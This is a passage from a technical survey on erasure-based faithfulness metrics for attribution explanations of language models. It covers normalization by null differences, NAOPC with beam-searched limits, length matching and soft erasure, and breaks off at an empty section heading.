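Knowledge that a large language model learned in training has a similar effect to a default class. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) rescales the log-likelihood of a model's whole output between its values for the full prompt and for an empty context, and limits the result to a fixed range. Its tests on Wikipedia biographies showed that models can write plausible text from memory when the selected sentences are missing. If a model can answer a question equally well without the supplied passages, the null difference is close to zero and the ratio has little meaning.

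Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, document the same instability in a neighbouring field. They look for circuits, small parts of a language model's network that reproduce its answer to one question. The usual score is the share of the gap between the original question and a corrupted version that the circuit recovers. Performance here is the probability of the correct option minus the average probability of the three wrong ones. Three multiple-choice questions put to a small Llama model had these results:

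| Original question | Corrupted question | Circuit | Usual score | Their replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.10 | 2.15 | 0.00 |
| 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 1.32 | 0.68 |
| 0.96 | 0.53 | −0.13 | −1.57 | 0.00 |

In the first row, the gap is only 0.12. In the second, the model did better on the corrupted question than on the original, so the denominator is negative. As a result, a circuit that performed worse than the model did on either version scores above 1. Their replacement divides the absolute difference between the model and the circuit by the absolute gap, caps the result at 1 and subtracts it from 1. Applied to rationales, it would penalize a rationale that raises the probability as much as one that lowers it by the same amount.

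This keeps the score between 0 and 1, but doesn't make it stable when the denominator is small. A change of 0.01 would still lower Text 2's score from 0.667 to 0.333.

If the predicted class is at least as probable on the empty input as on the full text, N is zero and both normalized scores are undefined, so the evaluator has to choose a rule for such texts. Leaving them out is reasonable if the evaluator fixes the minimum null difference in advance and reports how many texts it excludes from each class. Otherwise, the exclusions could remove most of one class without readers noticing. The number of excluded texts also shows how often the model's prediction did not depend on having any text.

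### Clipping and scores above 1

The formulas clip values in two places. The first clip sets negative drops to zero, which can affect a comparison when one method often finds rationales that raise the model's confidence. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), one attribution method had an average sufficiency of −0.028 when a mask token replaced the removed words. Clipping each drop before averaging would have made this average zero or higher. For example, drops of −0.10 and 0.044 average −0.028 unclipped and 0.022 clipped. Carton and colleagues found little difference between clipped and unclipped scores for human rationales, but clipping could have a larger effect on a method that searches for the most sufficient words.

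The second clip limits the finished ratio to the range from 0 to 1. Carton and colleagues reasoned that no rationale should be much less sufficient than an empty one or much more comprehensive than the whole text. This assumption can fail when a text contains evidence for both classes, and clipping can then give clearly different rationales the same score. In text 1, the empty input has a probability of 0.50. Rationales that score 0.45 and 0.10 alone both receive a normalized sufficiency of 0, although the second pushes the model strongly towards the other class. Likewise, removals that leave probabilities of 0.48 and 0.05 both receive a normalized comprehensiveness of 1.

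Without the second clip, scores can exceed 1. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) tests explanations that describe a language model's internal state as a combination of learned features. It removes the 32 most important features and measures the drop in the next token's logit (the model's raw score before conversion to a probability). It then divides this drop by the absolute difference between the logits with all the features and with none. If the logit is 2.0 with all the features, 1.5 with none and 0.5 without the top 32, the score is 3. The remaining features lower the token's logit, so removing only the top 32 causes a larger drop than removing all the features.

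The absolute value also hides cases where the features as a whole made the token less likely. If the logit is 2.0 with all the features, 2.5 with none and 1.5 without the top 32, the score is 1, the same as for an explanation that accounts for the whole effect of the features. In the version by Carton and colleagues, N would be zero and the score undefined, so the evaluator would at least notice the problem. The same paper averages its ratio over several numbers of removed features and calls the result nAOPC. Its denominator is the gap between the full and the empty input, whereas the similarly named normalized AOPC of Edin and colleagues uses the best and worst attainable scores.

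*ReAGent* (2024), which introduces an attribution method for generative language models, also leaves comprehensiveness without an upper limit. It replaces the drop in one token's probability with the Hellinger distance between the model's predictions for all possible next tokens:

H(P, Q) = (1/√2) × √[Σ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)²]

The distance is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. The change was made because a specific token's probability often fell almost to zero after any substantial damage to the prompt. With ordinary drops, s, c and N would then all roughly equal the original probability, so almost every rationale would score close to 0 on normalized sufficiency and close to 1 on normalized comprehensiveness. The Hellinger version divides by the distance between the predictions for the full prompt and for an input of zeros. The resulting ratio exceeds 1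 when a partly erased prompt changes the predictions more than the zeros do.

An evaluator who clips scores should report how many reached each limit. Scores above 1 or below 0 are worth inspecting before clipping, because they show that the full and empty inputs do not mark the ends of the range for that text.

### Notation for the baseline

Later papers write the denominator of normalized comprehensiveness in different ways. Carton and colleagues use Comp(1), the comprehensiveness of a rationale that includes every token, where 1 stands for a mask of ones. *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models*, *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* and *On the Impact of Temporal Concept Drift on Model Explanations* (2022) all use 1 − Suff(0), where 0 stands for a mask of zeros. Both expressions equal N because removing every token and keeping none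 leave the same empty input, and Carton and colleagues state this identity. The difference is only notation, as long as the papers construct the empty input in the same way.

*Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* names Comp(0) as the baseline in its text, but its printed formula divides by 1 − Suff(0), and following the formula gives the right result. Dividing by Comp(0) would be an error because Comp(0) is always zero. It is the comprehensiveness of a rationale with no tokens, and removing no tokens doesn't change the model's output.

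*Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (Li, He and colleagues, 2023) also prints the usual formulas but describes Suff(0) as the sufficiency of an input from which no token has been erased. The intact text has a reversed sufficiency of 1, so the denominator would again be zero. The paper reports ordinary finite scores, so the description is probably a slip. Anyone reimplementing the metrics can check the code by scoring the whole text and an empty rationale, which should give 1 and 0 respectively on both metrics whenever N is positive.

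### What counts as an empty input

The choice of empty input changes the scores. Carton and colleagues keep only the special tokens that mark the beginning and divisions of the input. *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* (Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2022) replaces the token embeddings with a sequence of zeros, as do several later papers. The court-case study masks all the text. A model may have a different default for each of these inputs, and a sequence of zeros or masks can also retain the length of the original text.

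Suppose that text 1 has a probability of 0.50 when all its words are deleted but 0.70 when they are masked. If the other probabilities stay the same, switching from deletion to masking reduces the null difference from 0.45 to 0.25. Normalized sufficiency falls from 0.667 to 0.40, while normalized comprehensiveness rises from 0.778 to 1.40, which is clipped to 1. Changing only the baseline therefore makes the same rationale look worse on sufficiency and perfect on comprehensiveness.

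Evaluators should therefore build the empty input with the same operation they use to remove parts of the text. If they mask the rationale but delete everything for the baseline, a rationale containing the whole text won't necessarily have a normalized comprehensiveness of 1. Matching the operations makes the scale consistent, but if the model's prediction for an empty input is largely arbitrary, as Hase and colleagues warned, this arbitrariness affects every normalized score for the text through N.

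When a task includes a question or claim, the evaluator must also decide whether to keep it in the empty input. Carton and colleagues join the question and document into one text, so their empty input contains neither. If the evaluator keeps the question, the null difference measures only what the document adds. This is usually more useful when a language model answers from supplied passages, because the explanation concerns the passages and the model always receives the question.

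### Averaging over a dataset

There are two ways to calculate an average normalized score. The evaluator can normalize every text and average the results (the mean of ratios), or average the drops and the null differences separately and divide once at the end (the ratio of means). Suppose one text has a comprehensiveness of 0.40 and a null difference of 0.80, while another has 0.02 for both:

mean of ratios = (0.40/0.80 + 0.02/0.02) / 2 = 0.75

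ratio of means = (0.40 + 0.02) / (0.80 + 0.02) = 0.51

The ratio of means is a weighted average of the individual scores, with weights proportional to the null differences. In this example, the first text has about 98% of the weight, whereas the mean of ratios weights both texts equally. The ratio of means is also more stable here. If the second text's comprehensiveness is 0.01 instead of 0.02, the mean of ratios drops from 0.75 to 0.50, but the ratio of means only drops from 0.512 to 0.500.

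The formulas of Carton and colleagues apply to individual texts, so averaging their results gives a mean of ratios. This mean describes how well the explanations do on a typical text, but a few texts with tiny null differences can dominate changes in it. The ratio of means describes how much of the texts' total effect the rationales account for. It is more stable, but any class that the model predicts by default, such as the harmless comments in WikiAttack, contributes almost nothing to it. Reporting both averages for each class, along with the distribution of null differences, would show whether the conclusion depends on the choice of average.

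When averaging over removal thresholds for one text, the evaluator can divide each drop by N or divide the average drop by N and get the same result, because N is the same at every threshold. Clipping can make the results differ. With N = 0.40 and drops of 0.30 and 0.50, the ratios are 0.75 and 1.25. Clipping the second to 1 gives an average of 0.875, while averaging the drops first gives 0.40/0.40 = 1.

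Chance level still varies between datasets after normalization. Chrysostomou and Aletras trained BERT classifiers on six review datasets, tested each on its own kind of text and on two others, and averaged the normalized scores over the top 2, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens. Random token rankings scored from 0.16 to 0.41 on normalized sufficiency and from 0.12 to 0.27 on normalized comprehensiveness, so a score of 0 does not mean chance level.

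Normalized sufficiency can rise without the explanations getting better. When Chrysostomou and Aletras took a classifier trained on Yelp reviews and tested it on SST instead, the normalized sufficiency of their best attribution method, which scales attention weights by their gradients, rose from 0.32 to 0.45. But the score of random rankings rose from 0.23 to 0.41, so the method's lead over them shrank from 0.09 to 0.04.

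## Rescaling by the best and worst possible token orderings

Dividing by the null difference corrects for how much of a prediction comes from the text. But two models with the same null difference can still allow very different AOPC scores, because the average also depends on how many tokens each model uses and how it combines them. Edin and colleagues therefore search for the token orderings with the lowest and highest AOPC for each model and input, then rescale every explanation's score between these two limits.

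### Four small models

They demonstrate the problem with four models that take four features, each either 1 (present) or 0 (removed), and output a number instead of a class probability.

f₁ = 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄

f₂ = 0.0x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄

f₃ = 0.7(x₁ OR x₂) + 0.3(x₃ OR x₄)

f₄ = 0.7(x₁ AND x₂) + 0.3(x₃ AND x₄)

An OR pair counts if at least one of its features is present, like two synonyms that each make a review positive. An AND pair counts only if both are present, like two words that form a phrase. On the input (1,1,1,1), every model outputs 1. For each limit, the table shows a removal order that reaches it and the total drop after each removal.

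| Model | Limit | Removal order | Drops | AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ (linear) | Highest | x₄, x₂, x₁, x₃ | 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.75 |
| f₁ (linear) | Lowest | x₃, x₁, x₂, x₄ | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 1.0 | 0.50 |
| f₂ (linear) | Highest | x₃, x₄, x₂, x₁ | 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.90 |
| f₂ (linear) | Lowest | x₁, x₂, x₄, x₃ | 0.0, 0.1, 0.3, 1.0 | 0.35 |
| f₃ (OR) | Highest | x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄ | 0.0, 0.7, 0.7, 1.0 | 0.60 |
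| f₃ (OR) | Lowest | x₁, x₃, x₄, x₂ | 0.0, 0.0, 0.3, 1.0 | 0.325 |
| f₄ (AND) | Highest | x₁, x₃, x₂, x₄ | 0.7, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.925 |
| f₄ (AND) | Lowest | x₃, x₄, x₁, x₂ | 0.3, 0.3, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.65 |

In a linear model, the coefficients are the true contributions of the features on this input, so an attribution that lists them is correct. This attribution has a comprehensiveness of 0.75 on f₁ and 0.90 on f₂. Its sufficiency, for which lower is better, is 0.50 on f₁ and 0.35 on f₂. Both scores are worse for f₁ only because f₁ relies on more features. Edin and colleagues accept that relying on few features may be good in a model, but would measure it separately, using entropy.

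In f₃, removing one feature of a pair has no effect while the other remains, so no ordering can have a comprehensiveness above 0.60. In f₄, removing either feature disables the pair, and even the worst ordering scores 0.65, which is higher than the best ordering for f₃.

Each model's output falls from 1 to 0 when all features are removed, so all four have a null difference of 1. Dividing by it does not change any number in the table.

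The OR model also shows that the best comprehensiveness and the best sufficiency can require different rankings. For a linear model, the correct ranking achieves both. For f₃, a ranking with the best sufficiency, 0.325, has a comprehensiveness of at most 0.425, while the best possible is 0.60. Keeping one feature from each pair is enough to preserve the output, but lowering it quickly requires removing both features of the more important pair.

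### Normalized AOPC

Normalized AOPC (NAOPC) moves the limits to 0 and 1:

NAOPC = (AOPC − lower limit) / (upper limit − lower limit)

This formula comes from Edin and colleagues' algorithm. Their equation 8 instead subtracts the upper limit in the numerator, which would give scores from −1 to 0. The algorithm's formula also normalizes sufficiency, with 0 as the best score.

The correct attributions for f₁ and f₂ now both have a comprehensiveness of 1 and a sufficiency of 0. Normalizing can also reverse a comparison between the two models. Suppose an attribution for f₂ ranks the features x₃, x₁, x₂, x₄, putting the unused feature x₁ second. Its AOPC is 0.80, higher than the 0.75 of the perfect attribution for f₁. But its NAOPC is (0.80 − 0.35) / (0.90 − 0.35) = 0.82, while the perfect attribution for f₁ has an NAOPC of 1.

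NAOPC needs no separate correction for the null difference, because dividing all the drops by it would divide the numerator and the denominator by the same number. But a score of 0.5 doesn't mean the same thing for every model, since random orderings average 0.33 on f₃ and 0.67 on f₄.

The limits also depend on the removal grid. Edin and colleagues' limits apply to the full grid. An evaluator who uses ERASER's grid needs separate comprehensiveness and sufficiency limits for that grid.

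### Searching for the limits

The exact version of NAOPC tries all N! orderings of a text's N tokens, which is 24 orderings for four tokens and about 479 million for twelve. The model doesn't have to run that often, because many orderings pass through the same shortened texts. Twelve tokens have only 4,096 subsets, so a program can run the model once on each subset and build the best ordering for larger subsets from the best orderings for smaller ones. This makes the exact limits practical to compute for short texts, but the number of subsets reaches about a million at 20 tokens.

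For longer texts, Edin and colleagues use beam search, which follows a fixed number of promising orderings, the beam size B. The search for the upper limit works as follows:

1. Remove each token by itself, and keep the B tokens with the largest drops as the starts of B orderings.
2. Extend each ordering with every token it does not yet contain, and run the model on each resulting input.
3. Add the new drop to the ordering's running total, and keep the B orderings with the highest totals.
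4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the orderings contain every token, then divide the highest total by N.

The search for the lower limit keeps the smallest totals instead. At each step, each search tries every remaining token as the next one in up to B orderings, starting with N tokens, then N − 1, and so on. The two searches together need about B × N² runs of the model, compared with N for plain AOPC.

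Beam search can miss the best ordering. In the OR model f₃, removing any single feature causes no drop, so all four are tied after the first step. With a beam size of 1, the search might keep the ordering that starts with x₃. It would then remove x₄, for a drop of 0.3, and end with an upper limit of 0.40 instead of 0.60. A ranking that correctly put x₁ and x₂ first would then have an NAOPC of (0.60 − 0.325) / (0.40 − 0.325) = 3.67.

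To choose the beam size, Edin and colleagues start at 1 and double it until the limits have changed by less than a set threshold twice in a row. In the example, a beam size of 2 might keep x₃ and x₄ and again find 0.40, but a beam size of 4 keeps all the features and finds 0.60. Requiring two stable results in a row prevents the search from stopping at 0.40. Since an incomplete search can only make the range too narrow, any score below 0 or above 1 is a sign that the beam is too small, although scores between 0 and 1 don't prove that it is large enough.

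*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) states that the search is much easier when the best set of n features always contains the best set of n − 1 features. One ordering is then best at every size, so it also has the highest average on any removal grid. Linear models meet this condition, but a text classifier can violate it. For example, "superb" may be the most influential single word, while deleting "not" and "boring" together has a larger effect than deleting any pair that includes "superb".

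### Results for twelve models

Edin and colleagues tested NAOPC on five datasets: Yelp, IMDB and SST-2 for sentiment, AG-News for classifying news texts, and SNLI for sentence pairs. They used twelve public models based on BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa or GPT-2, each trained on one of the datasets. Of the eight attribution methods, two use the network's internals (attention weights and DecompX), three use gradients (InputXGrad, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT), and three alter the input (LIME, KernelSHAP and single-token occlusion).

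An exhaustive search was possible for 339 Yelp reviews and 66 SST-2 sentences of up to twelve tokens. The limits varied widely between models and between texts for the same model. On these short texts, beam search with a beam size of 5 produced almost the same rankings as exhaustive search.

For longer texts, they took 1,000 examples from each dataset except SST-2, from which they took 400. Median lengths ranged from 19 words for SST-2 to 132 for IMDB. They compared the rankings before and after normalization using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if every pair keeps its order, 0 if half the pairs do, and −1 if none do.

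| Dataset | Models, comprehensiveness | Models, sufficiency | Methods, comprehensiveness | Methods, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

On Yelp, normalizing sufficiency changed the order of roughly a quarter of the model pairs but less than 2% of the method pairs. On AG-News, more than a third of the model pairs changed order on comprehensiveness. For sufficiency on SNLI, normalizing changed the ranking of the methods but not that of the models, although Edin and colleagues describe the larger effect on models as consistent across all the datasets. The SNLI and AG-News figures are less reliable because each dataset had only three models, and swapping two neighbours in a ranking of three lowers the correlation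 from 1 to 0.33.

Large differences between models remained after normalization. On Yelp, DecompX had a normalized comprehensiveness of 0.75 for a BERT model and 0.44 for a RoBERTa model, both trained on IMDB. All the other methods also did much worse on the RoBERTa model. Edin and colleagues suspect that the methods' simplifying assumptions, such as that features act independently, fit this model poorly. Alternatively, the RoBERTa model may behave erratically on masked text, which could raise the upper limit above what any reasonable explanation could score.

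A beam size of 5 was enough for every dataset except AG-News, which needed 1,000. Text length cannot be the reason, because the AG-News texts had a median of 37 words, fewer than the Yelp texts. Edin and colleagues suggest that AG-News models may depend on groups of words whose effect appears only when all of them are removed, but they didn't test this.

With a beam size of 5, normalizing the scores for a 100-token text took about a minute for BERT on an A100 graphics processor. A text of 512 tokens, BERT's maximum, took about ten minutes. By the B × N² formula, a 37-token text with a beam size of 1,000 needs about 1.4 million runs, slightly more than a 512-token text with a beam size of 5. The limits do not depend on the attribution method, so an evaluator can calculate them once for each model and text and reuse them.

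### What rescaling can and cannot reorder

All attributions for one model and one input share the same limits, so NAOPC cannot change their order. Dataset averages can change order because the width of the range varies between texts. In this invented example, methods A and B explain the same model on two texts:

| | Limits | AOPC of A | AOPC of B | NAOPC of A | NAOPC of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
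| Text 1 | 0.30 to 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Text 2 | 0.60 to 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Mean | | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

A is better on text 1 and B is better on text 2 both before and after normalization, but the order of their averages reverses. Subtracting B's normalized average from A's cancels the lower limits and leaves the average difference in AOPC, with each text's difference divided by the width of its range. The range for text 2 is a fifth as wide as the range for text 1, so its differences count five times as much. This reweighting is the only way normalization can change the ranking of methods for a single model.

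Averaging raw AOPC gives more weight to texts on which a good ranking makes a large difference to the output. NAOPC measures how close each explanation came to the best possible one and weights every text equally, so it can magnify trivial differences on texts with a very narrow range of AOPC. Neither average is automatically the right one. If every ordering has the same AOPC, as for a one-token text, NAOPC is undefined, and the evaluator needs a rule for excluding such texts, as with a null difference of zero.

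Comparisons between models are different because each model has its own limits, even on the same text. The lower limits don't cancel, so rescaling can change the models' order on a single input, as it did for f₁ and f₂. Edin and colleagues suspect that other metrics have the same problem. For example, if a metric counts how many tokens must be removed before the predicted class changes, a model that relies on few tokens will tend to score better regardless of how faithful its explanations are.

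### The solvability objection

Finding the upper limit means finding the ranking with the highest possible score. If a higher score means a more faithful explanation, that ranking should be the most faithful explanation, and evaluators would have no reason to use LIME or DecompX. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, call a metric solvable if a search can find the explanation that scores best on it. NAOPC's beam search is based on theirs.

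Zhou and Shah searched for rankings that maximize comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, using a RoBERTa sentiment classifier and SST sentences averaging 19 words. With a beam size of 100, their search scored 0.720. LIME, the best existing method they tested, scored 0.649, and random rankings scored 0.006. With a beam size of 1, the search still scored 0.697 and took 0.38 seconds per sentence, compared with 4.75 seconds for LIME.

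The obvious worry is that the search exploits quirks of the metric or the model. Zhou and Shah checked for this in three ways:

- **Other metrics.** Their rankings needed to remove the fewest tokens to change the predicted class, 25.2% on average against 28.1% for LIME. They did less well on a metric that correlates each token's attribution with the effect of removing it alone, scoring 0.438 against 0.527 for LIME.
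- **Noise.** If the search had relied on accidental effects of particular word combinations, small changes to a ranking should have destroyed its advantage. Adding random noise to the ranks lowered some of its scores slightly faster than those of other methods, but it stayed ahead on comprehensiveness even with many words out of order.
- **Known answers.** They gave the training sentences random labels and added words or sentences that revealed the label, so that an accurate model had to use the additions. When the additions were single words, the search found them every time. When they were whole sentences added for both classes, it placed 67% of the added words at the top, compared with 72% for LIME and occlusion. When only one class had added sentences, it did best, with 92% against 84% for LIME.

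They conclude that the concerns are mostly unfounded and recommend the search as an explanation method. The evidence supports a weaker conclusion. The search produced good explanations, but the ranking with the best erasure score did not always best identify what the model used. Deleting a sentence that marks one class does not create an example of the other class, so the search missed some evidence in the tests with text added to both classes.

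Occlusion scores each token by the effect of removing it alone, so it is guaranteed a perfect 1.0 on the correlation metric above. However, its comprehensiveness was only 0.509, compared with 0.682 for LIME. A perfect score on a solvable metric can simply mean that the explanation and the metric define importance in the same way.

The retraining experiments of Hase and colleagues are another reason for caution, because a search for the best score may also reward erratic behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. Zhou and Shah acknowledge that deleting words from the input of an ordinary classifier, as they did, can create such inputs.

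Møller and colleagues defend direct optimization for image classifiers. They train an additional network to rank the parts of an image so that the classifier's output recovers as quickly as possible when the highest-ranked parts are added first. They argue that if these recovery curves measure a desirable property, optimizing them is a principled way to produce explanations. Their rankings also did well on tests of robustness and of how few features must be removed, and passed a test of whether explanations respond to randomizing the model's parameters. These results are better evidence for the rankings than a high score on the curve the network was trained to optimize.

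Evaluators can still use the search to set a scale despite this objection, because the upper limit is simply the highest score the search found, whether or not the ranking behind it is a good explanation. But NAOPC has every weakness of AOPC, the erasure score it rescales. A value of 0.9 means that a ranking's AOPC is close to the maximum, not that the explanation captures 90% of the model's reasoning. If the best ordering gets its score from erratic model behaviour, the upper limit is too high and sensible explanations look worse than they should.

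### Normalization in papers from 2026

Edin and colleagues published NAOPC at the ACL conference in July 2025. Two of them also worked on *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, which compares five language models with versions that have up to 16 attention layers removed. It concludes from raw comprehensiveness and sufficiency that removing layers often makes explanations less faithful, but each removal produces a different model with its own limits on those scores.

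Removing 16 layers from Qwen-3 8B lowered LIME's comprehensiveness on SST-2 from 0.354 to 0.280, which is worse, and its sufficiency from 0.367 to 0.216, which is better. Lower model confidence could explain both changes, and *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* acknowledges that it tends to reduce both scores. In an extreme case, Mistral 7B's accuracy on BoolQ fell from 0.836 to 0.501, comprehensiveness from 0.344 to −0.003 and sufficiency from 0.145 to 0.053. If a model's output barely changes with its input, every explanation will score close to zero on both metrics. The raw scores therefore can't distinguish worse explanations from a narrower range of attainable scores.

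The computation required is a serious obstacle to normalizing these results. The study covers five models at 17 stages of layer removal, with 200 texts from each of eight datasets, or 136,000 combinations of model and text. With a beam size of 5, each 100-token text would need about 50,000 runs of a model with billions of parameters. The experiments had already taken more than 6,000 GPU hours. Normalizing a small sample of texts for the original models and a few of the reduced ones would be more realistic.

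Some papers use the name NAOPC for other calculations. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) reports NAOPC for six language models and cites the original paper, but defines it as the average drop over the deletion steps, with no upper or lower limit, which is ordinary AOPC. This is adequate for the paper's main purpose, comparing attribution methods on the same model and prompt, but the values are not comparable across the six models or with true NAOPC scores.

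In *Efficient KernelSHAP Explanations for Patch-based 3D Medical Image Segmentation*, Brioso, Sichili and colleagues (2026) rescale their scores by the outputs for the full and the fully masked input. They describe this as similar in spirit to NAOPC, but it corrects for the null difference instead. They tested a model that marks lymph nodes and the spleen in CT scans, and divided each scan into whole organs, regular blocks, or blocks that follow organ boundaries. For explanations of falsely marked areas, the regular blocks had the highest average AOPC before rescaling and the lowest afterwards (0.53). The blocks that follow organ boundaries rose from the lowest to the highest (0.82).

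Reweighting the eight test scans could contribute to this reversal, but the order can also change on a single scan, because rescaling is guaranteed to preserve the order of explanations for one input only if they all share the same reference points. Here the reference points differ. The regular blocks include background that the organ-based divisions leave out, so removing every unit produces a different fully masked scan for each division, with its own null difference. Brioso and colleagues warn that comparing the divisions by these scores alone is not entirely fair, partly because a regular block can contain the area that the model is supposed to mark.

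## Removing the same amount of text for every method

Rescaling makes different models comparable, but a comparison of explanations is still unfair if one selects more text than another. Deleting 40 words from a review usually lowers the predicted probability more than deleting ten, and keeping only 40 words usually gives a prediction closer to that for the full review than keeping only ten. Longer rationales therefore tend to score better on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency, and the whole text is perfectly sufficient. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) rules out this trivial solution by also requiring rationales to be compact, limiting how many words they contain and how scattered those words are.

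In *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, Zhao and Aletras found that normalized sufficiency and comprehensiveness generally rose as they selected more tokens, even when they chose the tokens at random. But longer selections don't always score higher. *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models* chose a separate length for each text, which cut the average rationale from 20% to 15% of the text on MultiRC and from 10% to 7% on Evidence Inference. The shorter rationales were slightly less sufficient but usually more comprehensive, perhaps because the extra words in the longer ones were unnecessary.

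Longer citations also have an advantage when models are trained on erasure scores. *SelfCite* (2025) teaches a language model to cite the text behind its answers, and rewards citations that lower the answer's probability when removed and preserve it when they are the only text kept. Without a step that balances citation lengths, the fine-tuned model's citations on the question-answering dataset HotpotQA grew from an average of 105.7 tokens to 152.9, and their F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) fell from 71.5 to 60.5.

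### Matching lengths

The simplest remedy is to fix the same length for every method in advance, such as the top 20% of tokens. If one method chooses its own length, the evaluator can cut the others to match. *What made you do this?* (2018) used this approach with models of DNA sequences. Its own method finds a small part of the input that is enough to keep the model's output above a threshold. Rationales from LIME and Integrated Gradients, cut to the same lengths, had much less predictive power and often fell below the threshold.

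This kind of matching favors the method that sets the length. Zhao and Shan acknowledge the problem in *ReAGent*, where they used greedy search to look for the fewest tokens that preserve the model's output, then gave every attribution the resulting length. Each prompt contained a distracting sentence and a word that pointed to the answer. Greedy search always included the word, but only 66.7% of its rationales avoided the distracting sentence. Attention rollout, which traces attention through the network's layers, avoided the sentence in 93.0% of cases but included the word in only 35.7%.

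Exact matching is rarely possible when the units are whole sentences or passages. *A Fixed-Budget, Cluster-Aware Standard for LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives every evidence selector a 2,000-token budget to fill and reports how many tokens each one used. The median lengths ranged from 1,973 to 1,987 tokens, so length could hardly explain differences in the results. *Tree-of-Evidence* (2026) also measures sufficiency and comprehensiveness under strict evidence budgets.

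### Single tokens, pairs and phrases

For tasks that compare two texts, some explanation methods score pairs of tokens, one from each text, or pairs of longer phrases. Removing the highest-scoring item then deletes one token for an ordinary attribution, two for a token pair and usually more for a phrase pair. Comparing methods by their top three items would therefore give phrase pairs a large advantage.

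*Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) solves this by counting the distinct tokens in the top k phrase pairs for each text, then taking enough single tokens or token pairs to reach the same count. Suppose the top phrase pair for "A man sits on a couch" and "The man is laying down" is "sits on a couch" with "is laying down". This pair covers seven tokens, so an ordinary attribution gets its top seven. A token-pair method adds pairs until it also covers seven, though it may cover six or eight instead if the next pair contains two new tokens.

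Their scores use the predicted class rather than its probability. Comprehensiveness is the share of tests in which removing the selected tokens changes the predicted class, and sufficiency is the share in which keeping only those tokens preserves it, so higher is better for both. They tested BERT and BART, another pretrained language model, on SNLI and FEVER. They derived all three types of explanation from attention, Integrated Gradients or Shapley values (which average a token's effect over many combinations of other tokens). In these 12 comparisons, single tokens had the best comprehensiveness seven times and token pairs five times. Phrase pairs had the best sufficiency seven times and single tokens three times.

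Sun and colleagues explain that the context in a phrase makes it meaningful on its own but includes words that contribute little to the prediction. When the amount of text is fixed, those words take the place of more influential ones. The phrases' lead on sufficiency is less impressive on FEVER, where both kinds of pair struggled to beat random tokens, while single tokens beat them consistently.

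Even with matched token counts, the comparison is not fully neutral, because the phrase method determines how many tokens are removed and the random baseline matches the average count over the dataset, not the count for each text. The test also reduces every pair to a set of tokens, which discards the links between them. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, the thesis that includes this study, notes a trade-off for phrase pairs, which agree well with human annotations but score poorly on comprehensiveness.

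### Soft erasure

Even with matched lengths, an ordinary erasure test treats all the selected tokens alike. If two attributions have the same top two words, removing those words gives both the same score, even if one attribution scores the words 0.9 and 0.1 and the other 0.5 and 0.5. Zhao and Aletras therefore proposed soft erasure, the soft perturbation mentioned earlier. It works as follows:

1. Start with attribution scores aᵢ between 0 and 1.
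2. To test sufficiency, keep each number in token i's embedding with probability aᵢ and set the rest to zero.
3. To test comprehensiveness, keep each number with probability 1 − aᵢ instead.
4. Run the model on the altered embeddings, and divide the effect by that of an input consisting entirely of zeros.

For a token with a score of 0.8 and an embedding of 768 numbers, the sufficiency test keeps about 614 numbers and the comprehensiveness test about 154. Let X_keep and X_remove be the inputs from steps 2 and 3, and let N be the null difference, with the all-zero input as the empty one. The soft normalized scores are

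Soft-NS = 1 − max(0, p(ŷ | X) − p(ŷ | X_keep)) / N

Soft-NC = max(0, p(ŷ | X) − p(ŷ | X_remove)) / N

These are the normalized sufficiency and comprehensiveness formulas of Carton and colleagues with a different way of removing text. Higher is better for both.

For generated text, Zhao and Shan replace the probability drops with the Hellinger distance defined earlier. Let H_keep, H_remove and H₀ be the distances between the predictions for the full prompt and those for X_keep, X_remove and the all-zero input. Then

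Soft-NS = max(0, H₀ − H_keep) / H₀

Soft-NC = H_remove / H₀

For longer outputs, they calculate the scores at every fifth generated token and average them.

Soft erasure uses the whole attribution, so the evaluator does not have to choose a rationale length. Zhao and Aletras consider this a major advantage. They also found that the soft metrics preferred real attributions to random ones more often than ordinary erasure did. In one of their examples, Integrated Gradients gave similar scores to tokens throughout a news article. Removing the top 20% of tokens gave a normalized comprehensiveness of 0.186, slightly below the 0.194 for random scores. With soft erasure, the values were 0.997 for Integrated Gradients and 0.003 for random scores.

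However, an attribution could get such a result without identifying the important words. If it gives every token a score close to 1, the sufficiency test keeps almost the whole text and the comprehensiveness test removes almost all of it. Both soft scores are then close to 1. This is the same problem as with the whole-text rationale, but it is harder to notice because nobody has chosen a rationale length.

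### How the average score affects the result

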